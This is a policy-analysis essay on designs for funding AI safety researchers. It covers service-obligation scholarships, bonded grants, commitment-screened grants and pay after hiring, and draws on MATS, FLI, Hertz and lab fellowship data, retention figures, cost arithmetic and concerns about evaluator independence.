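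Every fellow has to make the pledge, so it doesn't help the foundation choose between candidates, except by deterring the few who object to it. The foundation chooses through interviews. In 2025 it received more than 1,000 applications and appointed 19 fellows, according to the Hertz Foundation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). One of its selection criteria is the difference the award is likely to make to the student's research, which Michigan State University's *Hertz Fellowship*, a guide for applicants, calls "leverage". This criterion addresses the problem of paying for what would have happened anyway. A funder of AI safety researchers could similarly ask how much an award is likely to change a researcher's career.

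There is little evidence on whether fellows keep the pledge. The Hertz Foundation's *Made for this Moment in History* (2021) describes fellows who turned their research to COVID-19 and presents this as an example of the pledge being kept, but many scientists who had made no pledge did the same. The foundation's *52 Finalists Named for the 2025 Hertz Fellowships* counts more than 3,000 patents, more than 375 companies and 53 members of the National Academies. These totals show that the foundation picks very able people, but they don't measure whether fellows kept the pledge.

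The foundation could learn more by comparing fellows with the finalists it turns down, about 33 in 2025. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the pledge.

### The Future of Life Institute's condition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, attaches a stricter promise to its Vitalik Buterin fellowships. These fund doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes such as human extinction. The doctoral award covers five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses.

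The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* gives the exact statement that each fellow must confirm. The statement begins with the fellow acknowledging that they are aware of FLI's view that moving from the fellowship to certain companies, "even on a safety team", is "a net negative for humanity". These are companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding AI regulation. The statement names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

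The fellow then agrees to donate half of their "gross compensation each month", including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. The donation goes to a charity that both the fellow and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) accept. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* sets the same condition, word for word, for researchers on an $80,000 stipend.

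Fellows therefore do not have to share FLI's opinion and may take the job, but they must promise to donate the money. The statement does not include a penalty for breaking the promise, a way for FLI to check compliance, or an end date for the donations. Unlike the Hertz pledge, the promise is not described as non-binding.

A fellow who kept the promise would lose most of the financial reason to join a lab. On the $300,000 salary used earlier, the fellow would donate $150,000 a year, which would shrink the pay gap with a $90,000 government post from $210,000 to $60,000 before tax. The lab could not easily make up the difference, because half of any rise would also go to charity. It would have to pay $600,000 to leave the fellow with $300,000. By comparison, paying off a CyberCorps scholar's debt would add only 21% to two years' salary.

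FLI's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A doctoral student who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to soften a paper that criticises it, and the condition weakens that reason. A donor who believes the labs' race is dangerous may also object to paying to train the labs' future staff. Unlike the Hertz pledge, this promise can sort applicants, because those who plan to join a lab would have to change their plans to keep it, while those who plan to stay at a university would not.

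One objection is that the condition targets the wrong departures. A fellow who leaves research for a hedge fund or a small company selling AI products owes nothing, while one who spends the next decade on alignment research at Anthropic gives away half their pay. Anyone who counts safety work at frontier labs as part of the field would see this as a penalty for staying in it. FLI would reply that this work helps the companies race. The disagreement is about whether safety teams at labs do good, which no selection method can settle.

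The wording also leaves room for dispute. A student who signs now may finish in five years, and the statement does not specify whether a company on the list would still count if it were campaigning for regulation by then. The two years start when the student completes the fellowship, so it is unclear what a student who drops out in the third year to join a lab would owe. A student could also avoid the donation by spending two years at a university before joining a lab.

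The condition may put off strong applicants who have no plans to join a lab but don't want to rule it out at 22. FLI's fellowship pages do not show how many people have declined an award because of it, or whether any fellow has donated. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026. It said it was pausing to reassess the programme's direction and gave no date for reopening.

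## Where AI safety fellows go without an obligation

The Future of Life Institute is unusual in asking its fellows to make a commitment about their next job. Most AI safety fellowships pay a stipend for a few months, provide a mentor and let fellows go wherever they like afterwards. These short programmes have become the usual way for young researchers to enter the field, so what their alumni do next is the closest thing to a test of funding researchers without an obligation.

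### How MATS pays and chooses its fellows

The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. It had 631 alumni by August 2026. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers 12 weeks of research under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. Fellows get $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power. Terms vary by round. The autumn 2026 round lasted 10 weeks and paid $5,000 a month, according to MATS.

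Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. A fellow who takes the full 12-month extension receives about $110,000 in stipends in total, not far short of the $126,000 CyberCorps award in the earlier example, and can then take any job without owing anything. MATS accepts all nationalities and reports that about half its fellows are international. Most of those fellows would have been ineligible for CyberCorps.

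About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and MATS (2026) describes how it chose among them. A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then graded the rest against written criteria. The top 600 or so applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. For experimental research, the score was:

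Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplies the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they want to join, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. A physicist with a research mark of 90 and experience in a distant area would get 54, which is less than someone with a mark of 60 who had already worked on the topic.

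The MATS formula gives no separate weight to commitment. Applicants describe their motivation on the first form, and mentors can consider it when they rank people. Otherwise, commitment raises the score only indirectly, through the multiplier for direct experience, because people with that experience have usually chosen to spend time on the subject. MATS selects mainly for ability, so the share of its alumni who stay in the field is weak evidence about how well a funder can screen for commitment.

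### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 in total, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Computing and other research costs add about $15,000 a month, which brings the total to about $125,000 per fellow, as much as two years of CyberCorps in the example. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose. They work mainly with publicly available models and tools, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, so they get mentoring from the lab but little access to its internal systems.

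More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past rounds went on to work full-time on safety at the company. Anthropic has little need for a service obligation, because it can offer the well-paid jobs that other funders have to compete with. It also sees four months of a fellow's work before deciding whether to hire them. Anthropic might have hired some of these people without the fellowship.

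OpenAI's version is a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentors, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. They do not get access to the company's internal systems, according to OpenAI (2026). The first group has not finished, so there are no outcomes yet.

Similar schemes now exist for experienced people. Anthropic is recruiting professors, company founders and senior engineers for placements of six weeks to six months, paid at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. MATS has started a residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year, at $155,000 to $285,000, according to its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Like the US Tech Force, these schemes pay people as they work, so anyone who leaves early has little to repay.

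### How many alumni stay

Five figures are available for the share of alumni working in AI safety.

| Alumni | Share in AI safety | Who judged what counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four rounds, 72 replies in 2024 | 78% | The alumni |
| MATS, fourth round onwards, 106 replies in late 2025 | About 95% | The alumni |
| MATS, everyone who finished before 2025 | 80% | MATS |
| MATS, everyone who finished before 2026 | 75% | MATS |
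| Nine fellowships, 647 profiles | About 80% | One researcher |

The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety is usually quoted as 80%. MATS has sometimes given this figure for all its alumni, but its call for applicants more carefully limits it to those who graduated before 2025. By August 2026, MATS had moved the cut-off forward by a year and the figure had dropped to 75%. If the 2025 graduates make up a third of the larger group, and the rate for older alumni stayed at 80%, only 65% of the 2025 graduates work in the field. Some of them may still be finishing degrees. It's also possible that the rate fell because older alumni left the field. MATS could settle this by publishing the rate for each round.

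MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ended in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or closely related work, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people.

About 85 alumni did not reply. If they were as likely as the others to be in the field, the true rate was 78%. If they were half as likely, it was 57%. It could have been as low as 36%, if none of them were in the field, or as high as 90%, if all of them were. As with the CyberCorps surveys, people who had left were probably less likely to reply, so the true rate was probably below 78%.

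Some direct evidence suggests that people who replied late differed from the other respondents. The published statistics include one respondent working on AI capabilities, or 1.4%. Two more people who put themselves in that category answered in September 2024, too late to be counted. If MATS received no other late replies, including these two would raise the share to three in 74, or 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which determines much of what the model can do. The third worked with safety start-ups at an incubator, so at least one of the late replies came from someone in pretraining. To its credit, MATS listed all three people in its report and published a correction to an earlier version.

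The people who did reply also chose their own labels, which are broad. "Conducting alignment research independently" could describe someone with a year's grant and a collaborator, or someone between jobs who is writing blog posts. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. A funder who wants people in stable research posts should start from the 49% figure, which still includes interns. The distinction between safety and capabilities work is also unclear. One of the three people in the capabilities group described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and someone else with the same job might have chosen the alignment label.

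The 2025 survey is harder to use. It had 123 respondents, a response rate of about 28% if MATS asked all 446 people it had trained by the end of that year. MATS analysed 106 of the responses. Its results by round add up to 101 people (95%) at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a frontier lab. At least 81 people must be in both groups, presumably because they work on a lab's safety team. But in the same analysis MATS concludes that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at an AI safety non-profit or company, which does not match its table.

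One possible reason is that 33 of the 106 respondents came from the eighth round, in summer 2025. They answered while still fellows or just after finishing, and may have given MATS or their mentor's lab as their employer. All 18 respondents in that round's extension group are listed as working at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. MATS warns that the survey is heavily skewed towards successful alumni and treats it as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Given these problems, the 95% and 81% figures are best ignored.

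### A dataset of 647 fellows

One researcher avoided the problem of people not replying by collecting public profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job. Of these people, 218 were from MATS and 118 were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which trains policy researchers. The rest were from smaller programmes such as ERA, Pivotal and Talos.

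About 80% of the sample appeared to be working in AI safety. The researcher extracted the data with AI tools, then judged each case personally without a formal definition of what counted, and describes the results as quick work that gives only a rough indication. The sample includes current fellows, who may count as working in AI safety only because they are still on a fellowship. People also write their own public profiles and can be slow to update them after leaving a field.

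The figure is close to the one MATS publishes, but this is weak confirmation because a third of the sample came from MATS. Both figures may also be based on the same generous definition of working in AI safety.

The dataset is more useful for showing how people move between programmes. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one after the fellowship that put them in the sample. In ERA, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% in MATS. A second fellowship can be a sensible way to get more training, but people may also take one because they cannot find a job. Counting them as placed would be like counting a CyberCorps scholar as placed because the university had found them another internship.

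### Can the field employ them all?

The size of the field gives another check on these rates. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, puts it at about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, with growth of about 25% a year. The 2025 figure counts staff at a list of organisations that focus on AI safety, about 620 in technical research and 490 in areas such as policy and advocacy.

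The list certainly undercounts the people doing the work. It includes 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, whereas another count puts the number at about 200 there and about 373 across four labs, or 3.4% of those labs' employees. The list also misses many academics who study AI safety without calling it that. The same reference page cites an estimate of "several thousand people" from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which includes researchers at labs and universities.

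Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people. At 25% annual growth, a field of 1,100 people adds 275 posts a year, and a field of 4,000 adds 1,000. Departures open some more posts, and some people are counted twice because they do two fellowships in a year, but the field still seems unlikely to have room for 80% of fellows.

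Graduates of the most selective programmes will probably do best, so a rate from MATS is a poor guide to what a new fellowship could expect. Posts are also scarce, and a contract that requires someone to work in AI safety for two years is of little use if there is no job for them, as CyberCorps scholars found with their own service obligations in 2025.

### Which employers they join

The figures for individual types of employer are much thinner than those for the field as a whole.

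**Frontier labs.** About 30 of the 647 people profiled (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, nearly a quarter of everyone who was not in AI safety. The researcher counted people on the labs' safety teams as working in AI safety and did not report how many there were. Anthropic's 35% shows that the number can be large, at least for a fellowship that a lab runs itself.

**Non-profits.** Fellows have started several non-profits. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, thought MATS had brought the group's work forward by more than a year. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or company in AI safety, and their effect is larger than that share suggests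 because founders create jobs for other people.

Neither MATS survey gives a reliable share of alumni who went to universities or governments. In 2024, some alumni described returning to doctorates with ideas they had developed at MATS, and one hoped to continue working on AI policy in the US government. Academics can be hard to put in one category. For example, one postdoctoral researcher worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

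**Capabilities work.** The 4% from the 2024 survey is based on what alumni said about their own work, while the 4.5% from the profiles counts everyone at a lab outside its safety teams, including people in jobs such as policy or security that may do little to make models more capable. Neither figure includes people who build AI products at ordinary technology companies.

### Joining a frontier lab: success or loss?

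Anthropic presents the hiring of its fellows as an achievement. MATS also treats a lab job as a normal next step, and says one track of its new residency is partly for alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". People who share this view point out that labs have the most capable models, the most computing power and many of the best supervisors. A new training method makes AI safer only if the companies that build AI use it, and a researcher inside a company can regularly argue for that. On this view, someone who studies alignment at Anthropic for ten years has done what the funder hoped for.

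The Future of Life Institute's condition reflects the opposite view, that even a safety job at a racing lab does net harm. Safety staff can make a lab's products easier to sell and its promises easier to believe, so their work may speed up the race. Donors also pay for much of the training. MATS relies on philanthropic money, so a lab that hires a MATS alumnus gets a researcher whom somebody else has found, taught and tested for months.

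A lab can also change its mind about safety work. OpenAI announced its fellowship in April 2026, hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Researchers on a dissolved team have to leave or find another role at the company, where most openings are in building models. And when an evaluator leaves an independent non-profit for the lab whose models it tests, the lab has one fewer outside critic.

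Some of this disagreement is about facts that funders could check. If a lab would have filled the same safety post with someone equally good, hiring a fellow adds almost nothing inside the lab and takes a researcher from some other organisation. If the lab created the post because it had found the right person, the field has gained. Funders could also survey alumni every year or two to learn how long they stay on safety teams. Alumni surveys cannot settle the remaining question of whether good safety work at a lab makes the whole race more or less dangerous.

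### Missing comparisons

MATS has asked alumni what difference it made. In 2024, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" is a weak claim. In 2025, the most common answer to how MATS had helped was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three help the fellow, but they may only affect which of several able applicants gets a job, not how many researchers the field has.

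In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without any stipend. They are probably the people most likely to stay in the field, so a high retention rate may be partly a selection effect.

None of the programmes has published the obvious comparison, between its fellows and the applicants it rejected. MATS could do so. About 480 people reached the last stage of its summer 2026 round without getting an offer, and MATS has their scores and, for many, the mentors' rankings. The NIH study of the Yellow Berets, by contrast, depended on index cards found by chance after more than 40 years.

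Comparing applicants just above and just below the top-600 cut-off would be a weak test of the fellowship's effect, because passing the cut-off only lets people apply to mentors. If passing raised the chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and a place raised the chance of working in AI safety by 30 points, the share working in AI safety would differ by only three points between the two groups, too little to detect among a few hundred people. Comparing the last people whom mentors accepted with the first on their waiting lists would work better, although mentors may rank people on qualities that also affect their careers.

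Rejected MATS applicants also apply elsewhere. If many of them get into ERA, Pivotal or Anthropic's programme, comparing them with MATS fellows measures the advantage of MATS over other fellowships and understates the effect of fellowships in general.

The other gap is the short follow-up period. MATS ran its first round in the winter of 2021–22, so its oldest alumni finished less than five years ago, and most finished much more recently. The 2024 survey reached people between several months and about two years after they finished. Up to ten years after their contracts ended, National Health Service Corps clinicians were still leaving the areas where they had served. AI safety alumni have no contract that ends on a set date, so they may leave the field more gradually, perhaps when a grant runs out or a lab makes an offer, but nobody has followed them for long enough to know.

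## Four ways to fund AI safety researchers and how each could fail

A funder who wants more people in alignment and evaluation research can choose among four designs. A government can offer a scholarship with a service obligation, as CyberCorps does. A foundation can make a bonded grant, which creates a similar obligation under a private contract. Either can make a commitment-screened grant, which selects recipients for their commitment to the field and lets them work where they like. The fourth option is to pay only after an employer has hired someone, through loan repayment, retention pay or the salary of a fixed-term public post.

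All four methods pay for some work that people would have done anyway, so comparing them fairly requires knowing how much each one spends per unit of additional work.

### What an added year costs

Cost per added researcher-year = (awards + administration − repayments) ÷ (years worked with the programme − years worked without it)

Suppose a program makes 100 awards of $150,000, each with a three-year service obligation, ignoring administrative costs for now. Of the 100 recipients, 67 serve all three years and 33 repay in full, and 50 would have worked for three years in the same kind of job without the award. These numbers are illustrative, although 67% is close to the completion rate of the state medical scholarships.

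The awards cost $15 million and repayments bring back $4.95 million, so the net cost is $10.05 million. The recipients work 201 years in total, 150 of which they would have worked anyway, so the programme adds 51 years at about $197,000 each.

| People who would have served anyway | Years added | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 141 | $71,000 |
| 40 | 81 | $124,000 |
| 50 | 51 | $197,000 |
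| 60 | 21 | $479,000 |
| 67 or more | None | No finite cost |

If 80 would have served anyway, the formula gives minus 39 years. Taken literally, that means the contract drove 13 willing people out of the work. A few people might leave because they resent the debt, but the funder's estimate of 80 was probably too high. Either way, the $10 million programme has added no years of service.

The funder can find every other input in its own accounts, but it has to estimate how many recipients would have served anyway. If it estimates 40 when the true number is 60, it will think each added year of service costs about a quarter of its true cost.

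The formula leaves out salaries, which the employers pay, and work done after the obligation ends. If the 17 extra people in the example each stayed two more years, the programme would add 85 years in total, at $118,000 each. The formula also counts a year in a strong research group the same as a year in a weak one.

The next table applies the formula to each design. Except in the last row, 50 of the 100 people would have served anyway.

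| Design | Assumption | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| Government scholarship | 67 serve, 33 repay in full | $197,000 |
| Foundation's bonded grant | 67 serve, the foundation recovers 30% of the debts | $265,000 |
| Commitment-screened grant | 67 serve, nobody repays | $294,000 |
| Commitment-screened grant | 75 serve, nobody repays | $200,000 |
| $50,000 for each year worked, paid after hiring | 67 serve | $197,000 |
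| $50,000 for each year worked, paid after hiring | Nine in ten of the years would have happened anyway | $500,000 |

### A government scholarship with service

This design suits a government that has its own posts to fill and cannot match private salaries. It also suits students who are citizens, need the money and would be content in public service.

Congress has considered a service-obligation scholarship for AI as a whole. The U.S. Senate's *AI Scholarship-for-Service Act* (2021), a bill from Senators Peters and Thune, would have had NSF pay tuition, fees and a stipend for up to three years in return for an equal period of government work. Agencies could have hired graduates without the usual competition and, once their service ended, moved them into permanent posts, also without competition. The move to permanent posts matters for retention, because scholars whose temporary appointments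 run out have to leave even if they want to stay.

The design needs enough jobs when each class graduates, and an office that checks who is serving. The bill would have made universities monitor their own graduates and send NSF proof of employment every year. In CyberCorps, a university's placement record affects its next grant. If the same were true of the AI scheme, universities would have had a reason not to check closely.

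A service-obligation scholarship can fail visibly, as CyberCorps did when agencies stopped hiring in 2025. It can also fail while every published figure looks good. If universities choose students who were already heading for government, nearly all of them will serve, but the programme will add almost nobody to the government workforce.

CyberCorps repayments go to the Treasury, so they don't offset the programme's own spending. In the example, an added year costs the programme $294,000.

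### A foundation's bonded grant

A foundation can fund foreign students and let recipients meet their service obligation in jobs that a government scholarship excludes, such as posts at METR, at the UK's AI Security Institute or in a university group abroad. A bonded grant therefore suits a funder who cares more about the field than about any one employer. The Future of Life Institute's donation promise is the closest thing to a bonded grant in AI safety, but a fellow who breaks it owes the institute no money.

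The foundation needs a contract that holds up in court, a list of qualifying employers, and a way to collect debts without the Treasury's help. If it recovers only about 30% of what it is owed, as the trucking company did, the cost of an added year rises from $197,000 to $265,000.

In a small scheme, administration can cost more than repayments bring in. Suppose tracking recipients and collecting debts costs $60,000 a year in staff time over three years of training and three of service. The total is $360,000 whether the foundation makes ten awards or a hundred. At 30% recovery, repayments bring in about $14,850 per award made, so a scheme with fewer than about 25 awards would spend more on enforcement than it got back. The obligation might still be worth having if it persuades enough people to serve, but the foundation cannot expect to profit from collecting.

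The most likely failure is that the foundation will be unwilling to collect the debts. Suing a 26-year-old who left for a better job would look bad, and the best applicants would hear about it. But if the foundation quietly forgives every debt, it will have paid for contracts and tracking, and probably put off some good applicants, without holding anyone to the commitment.

### A commitment-screened grant

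This design suits a funder who knows the field well enough to judge applicants, and applicants who already have a research record, such as a second-year doctoral student who has published an evaluation. Recipients can change direction as their research develops, and nobody has to decide whether their next job qualifies.

Since nobody repays a grant, it has to do better than an obligation in some other way. In the example, it nearly matches the government scholarship if 75 people serve instead of 67, or if 67 serve but only 42 would have done so anyway. The first seems achievable, since MATS counts about three-quarters of its alumni as working in AI safety. But nobody knows how many of them would be in the field without MATS.

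The two routes can also conflict, because stricter screening tends to select more people who would have entered the field anyway. If 80 recipients serve but 70 of them would have served without the grant, the retention rate is excellent, but each added year of service costs $500,000.

It can also fail without the funder finding out, because a recipient who owes nothing has little reason to answer a survey three years later. The funder can make the last instalment depend on a reply, or pay for replies. Either is far cheaper than running a bond.

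### Money after hiring

Here the funder sees the person and the job before it pays anything. If it pays $50,000 at the end of each year worked, it has nothing to collect from people who leave, and the formula for the cost of an added year simplifies to $50,000 divided by the share of years that people would not have worked without the payment. If that share is one in four, each added year costs $200,000.

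The share of funded years that are extra may be much smaller. Eligible applicants whom the National Health Service Corps could not afford to fund spent about nine-tenths of the next two years in shortage areas anyway. If only a tenth of the funded years are extra, each extra year costs $500,000. Retention pay can also go to people who would have stayed without it, as the Army found with its captains. A payment of $50,000 a year closes less than a quarter of the gap between a $90,000 government job and a $300,000 one at a frontier lab.

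This design suits people who already have the skills and are wavering over an offer, so the funder needs to know who is wavering.

A fixed-term public post pays the whole salary instead of topping it up. The General Services Administration (GSA) set up the U.S. Digital Corps in 2021 to place new technologists in federal agencies. According to the Corps, fellows hold paid full-time jobs for two years and can then convert to career posts. GSA (2024) reports that the program selected 70 fellows from more than 2,000 applications for 2024, and that more than 40 of those fellows would work on AI projects.

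Most fellows stay in government, although they aren't required to. Of the 71 who graduated in summer 2026, 87% were continuing in full-time government jobs (Kuang 2026, *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*). The first intake, in 2022, had a two-year retention rate of 97%, and 95% of its graduates planned to stay on (GSA 2024).

The 2026 figure is striking because the fellows served through the cuts of 2025, when nearly 20,000 technology employees left federal jobs, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). But Kuang directs the programme, and both sets of figures describe people on the day they graduated. The fellows had also got into government through a highly competitive process, so many probably wanted to work there. Their jobs three years after graduating would be better evidence.

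Tech Force, the larger scheme, shows how such posts can fail at the start. By May 2026 agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had begun work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 were at work in June and 500 in mid-November, half the goal for the first intake. Officials blamed slow onboarding and veterans' preference rules. Such posts can also fail when the two years end. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give fellows a faster route into permanent posts.

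To compare the cost of a fixed-term post with that of a scholarship, the funder has to include salaries in both. Adding a $90,000 government salary raises the cost of each year of work the scholarship adds from $197,000 to $287,000. If 100 people take two-year posts at $150,000, the government pays $30 million. If half of them would otherwise have worked for the government at $90,000, it saves $9 million and gains 100 years of work at $210,000 each. If three-quarters would have, each added year costs $330,000. Neither design is clearly cheaper, and the answer again depends on how many people would have come anyway.

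### Who decides that work counts as safety work

A medical funder can tell whether a doctor is treating patients in a poor county, but a funder of alignment research has to decide whether a job counts as safety work when its purpose is disputed. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also makes it a better product.

The 2021 Senate bill did not distinguish safety work from other AI work. Any job in the "AI mission" of a government body would have met the service obligation, and applicants had to show commitment to "advancing the field of AI". A student who wanted to build the most capable models possible would have met that requirement. A government that copied those terms would get AI staff, but whether any of them worked on safety would depend on luck.

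The funder can approve employers, which is simple but would count a fundraiser at a non-profit that tests AI models and exclude a professor studying deception by AI models in a general computer science department. Or it can approve individual jobs, but this requires people who understand the research, and they will often be unable to see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A foundation without the unusual access METR had negotiated would have to take a manager's word for what a former student on a lab's safety team does.

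Whoever approves the posts also gains power over the organisations. An institute that relies on subsidised graduates will hesitate to criticise the foundation that approves its posts. Politics makes this worse. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety research. An official who agreed with those attacks could remove such an evaluator from a government's list of approved organisations. If donors from the movement drew up the list instead, critics would call it a loyalty test.

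A panel that includes people from outside the funder would reduce the risk. It should decide whether a post qualifies before the recipient accepts it, and the decision should hold until the obligation ends. It should also publish its reasons, without names, so that students can guess how it will treat other jobs. The panel would not settle the dispute over safety teams at frontier labs. It needs a written position on them before anyone signs, and some good applicants will reject whichever position it takes.

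A bonded grant requires a new judgement of this kind every time a recipient changes jobs, whereas a commitment-screened grant requires only one, at the time of the award.

### Whether a bonded evaluator can object or leave

Evaluators are useful only if they can report bad news, and even without a bond they are under pressure not to. Under the White House's AI accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who is too harsh risks losing a customer.

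The main complaint about METR, the best-known outside evaluator, is already that it lacks independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the people they assess. For the last point, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant who lived with or dated the people they audited would be considered to have a conflict of interest. The essay is polemical, but a funder placing graduates at such organisations should expect the same criticism of them.

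A service obligation adds a debt. An evaluator with a $150,000 award and three years to serve might discover in month 14 that managers have removed a worrying result from a report. If the contract credits only whole years, as CyberCorps does, an evaluator who resigns must still repay $100,000 or work it off at another approved employer. There may be only a few of these, and the people who run them know each other, so someone who left their last job after accusing a manager of dishonesty will not find it easy to get hired.

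Even if the employer never mentions the debt, an evaluator who owes $100,000 will think longer about whether a result is really worrying.

Three contract terms would help. The funder can credit service by the month, so that nobody has a reason to stay silent until the next anniversary. It can stop the clock for a year after any resignation. It can also let a neutral person, not chosen by the funder or the employer alone, cancel the debt of someone who left over a suppressed finding. Some people would invent a finding to escape the debt, but this would add little to the cost. If five of the 100 recipients won release from an average debt of $75,000, and the foundation would otherwise have recovered 30% of it, each added year would cost about $2,200 more.

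The other designs put less pressure on people. A recipient of yearly retention pay who resigns loses the next $50,000 and owes nothing. Someone with an unbonded grant who resigns loses only the job.

A bond also lets a lab reward an evaluator by paying off the debt, so an evaluator who hopes for this has a reason to be lenient with the lab's models. The funder could ask testing organisations to disclose any job discussions between their staff and the companies they assess, and to move those staff to other work. Banning evaluators from joining the companies would be more effective, but California's rule against contracts that keep people out of a lawful profession might make such a ban unenforceable.

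### Few employers, and labs that can pay any debt

The two preceding problems are worse because researchers have so few employers to choose from. If thirty organisations qualify and five of them are hiring, a bonded researcher has little bargaining power. An employer who knows that a recipient would have to repay $50,000 for each year still owed can offer a salary almost that much lower and still keep them. Some of the scholarship would then go to the employer, which the researcher will mind even if a donor who already supports that employer may not.

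Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds the opposite shortage, with too few skilled people to staff independent auditing organisations. Under proposals such as one in Massachusetts, these organisations would get advance access to models, question the companies and make recommendations. The 2,000 or more people finishing safety fellowships in 2026 seem to be more than the field can employ, so the auditors probably lack experienced people in particular. Graduates of a 12-week fellowship can run tests, but few could lead an inspection of a frontier lab. If so, a scholarship that produces more beginners would increase competition for junior posts and leave the senior ones empty.

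Frontier labs can afford to pay off any realistic debt for the people they want most. The accord may draw more researchers to the labs, since each company has also agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, and those teams will recruit from the same small group.

In the example, the $4.95 million in repayments would pay for 33 more awards. But training takes three years, so the foundation would be replacing trained researchers with students.

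### A three-year lag

A student who signs in January 2027 and trains for three years will start work in early 2030 and finish a three-year obligation in early 2033. Auditors are needed much sooner. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. No scholarship can train auditors by then, so they will come from people who already do similar work. Money paid after hiring is therefore the only one of the four designs that could affect who takes the jobs.

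The demand may not last until 2030, because the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Legislation would make it more durable. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A student who signs now is relying on some of those laws passing.

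The work will also have changed. METR estimates how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled human, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, it would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold, from 27 hours to more than 13 years of full-time work.

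Few trends continue for ten doublings, and critics dispute the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At METR's estimated doubling time, an error of that size shifts the forecast by about four months.

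Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. At an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters estimate from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own real work, and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. If the gap stayed constant, horizons on real tasks would still grow about a thousandfold in three years, but would lag benchmark horizons by about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case horizons on real tasks would grow more slowly.

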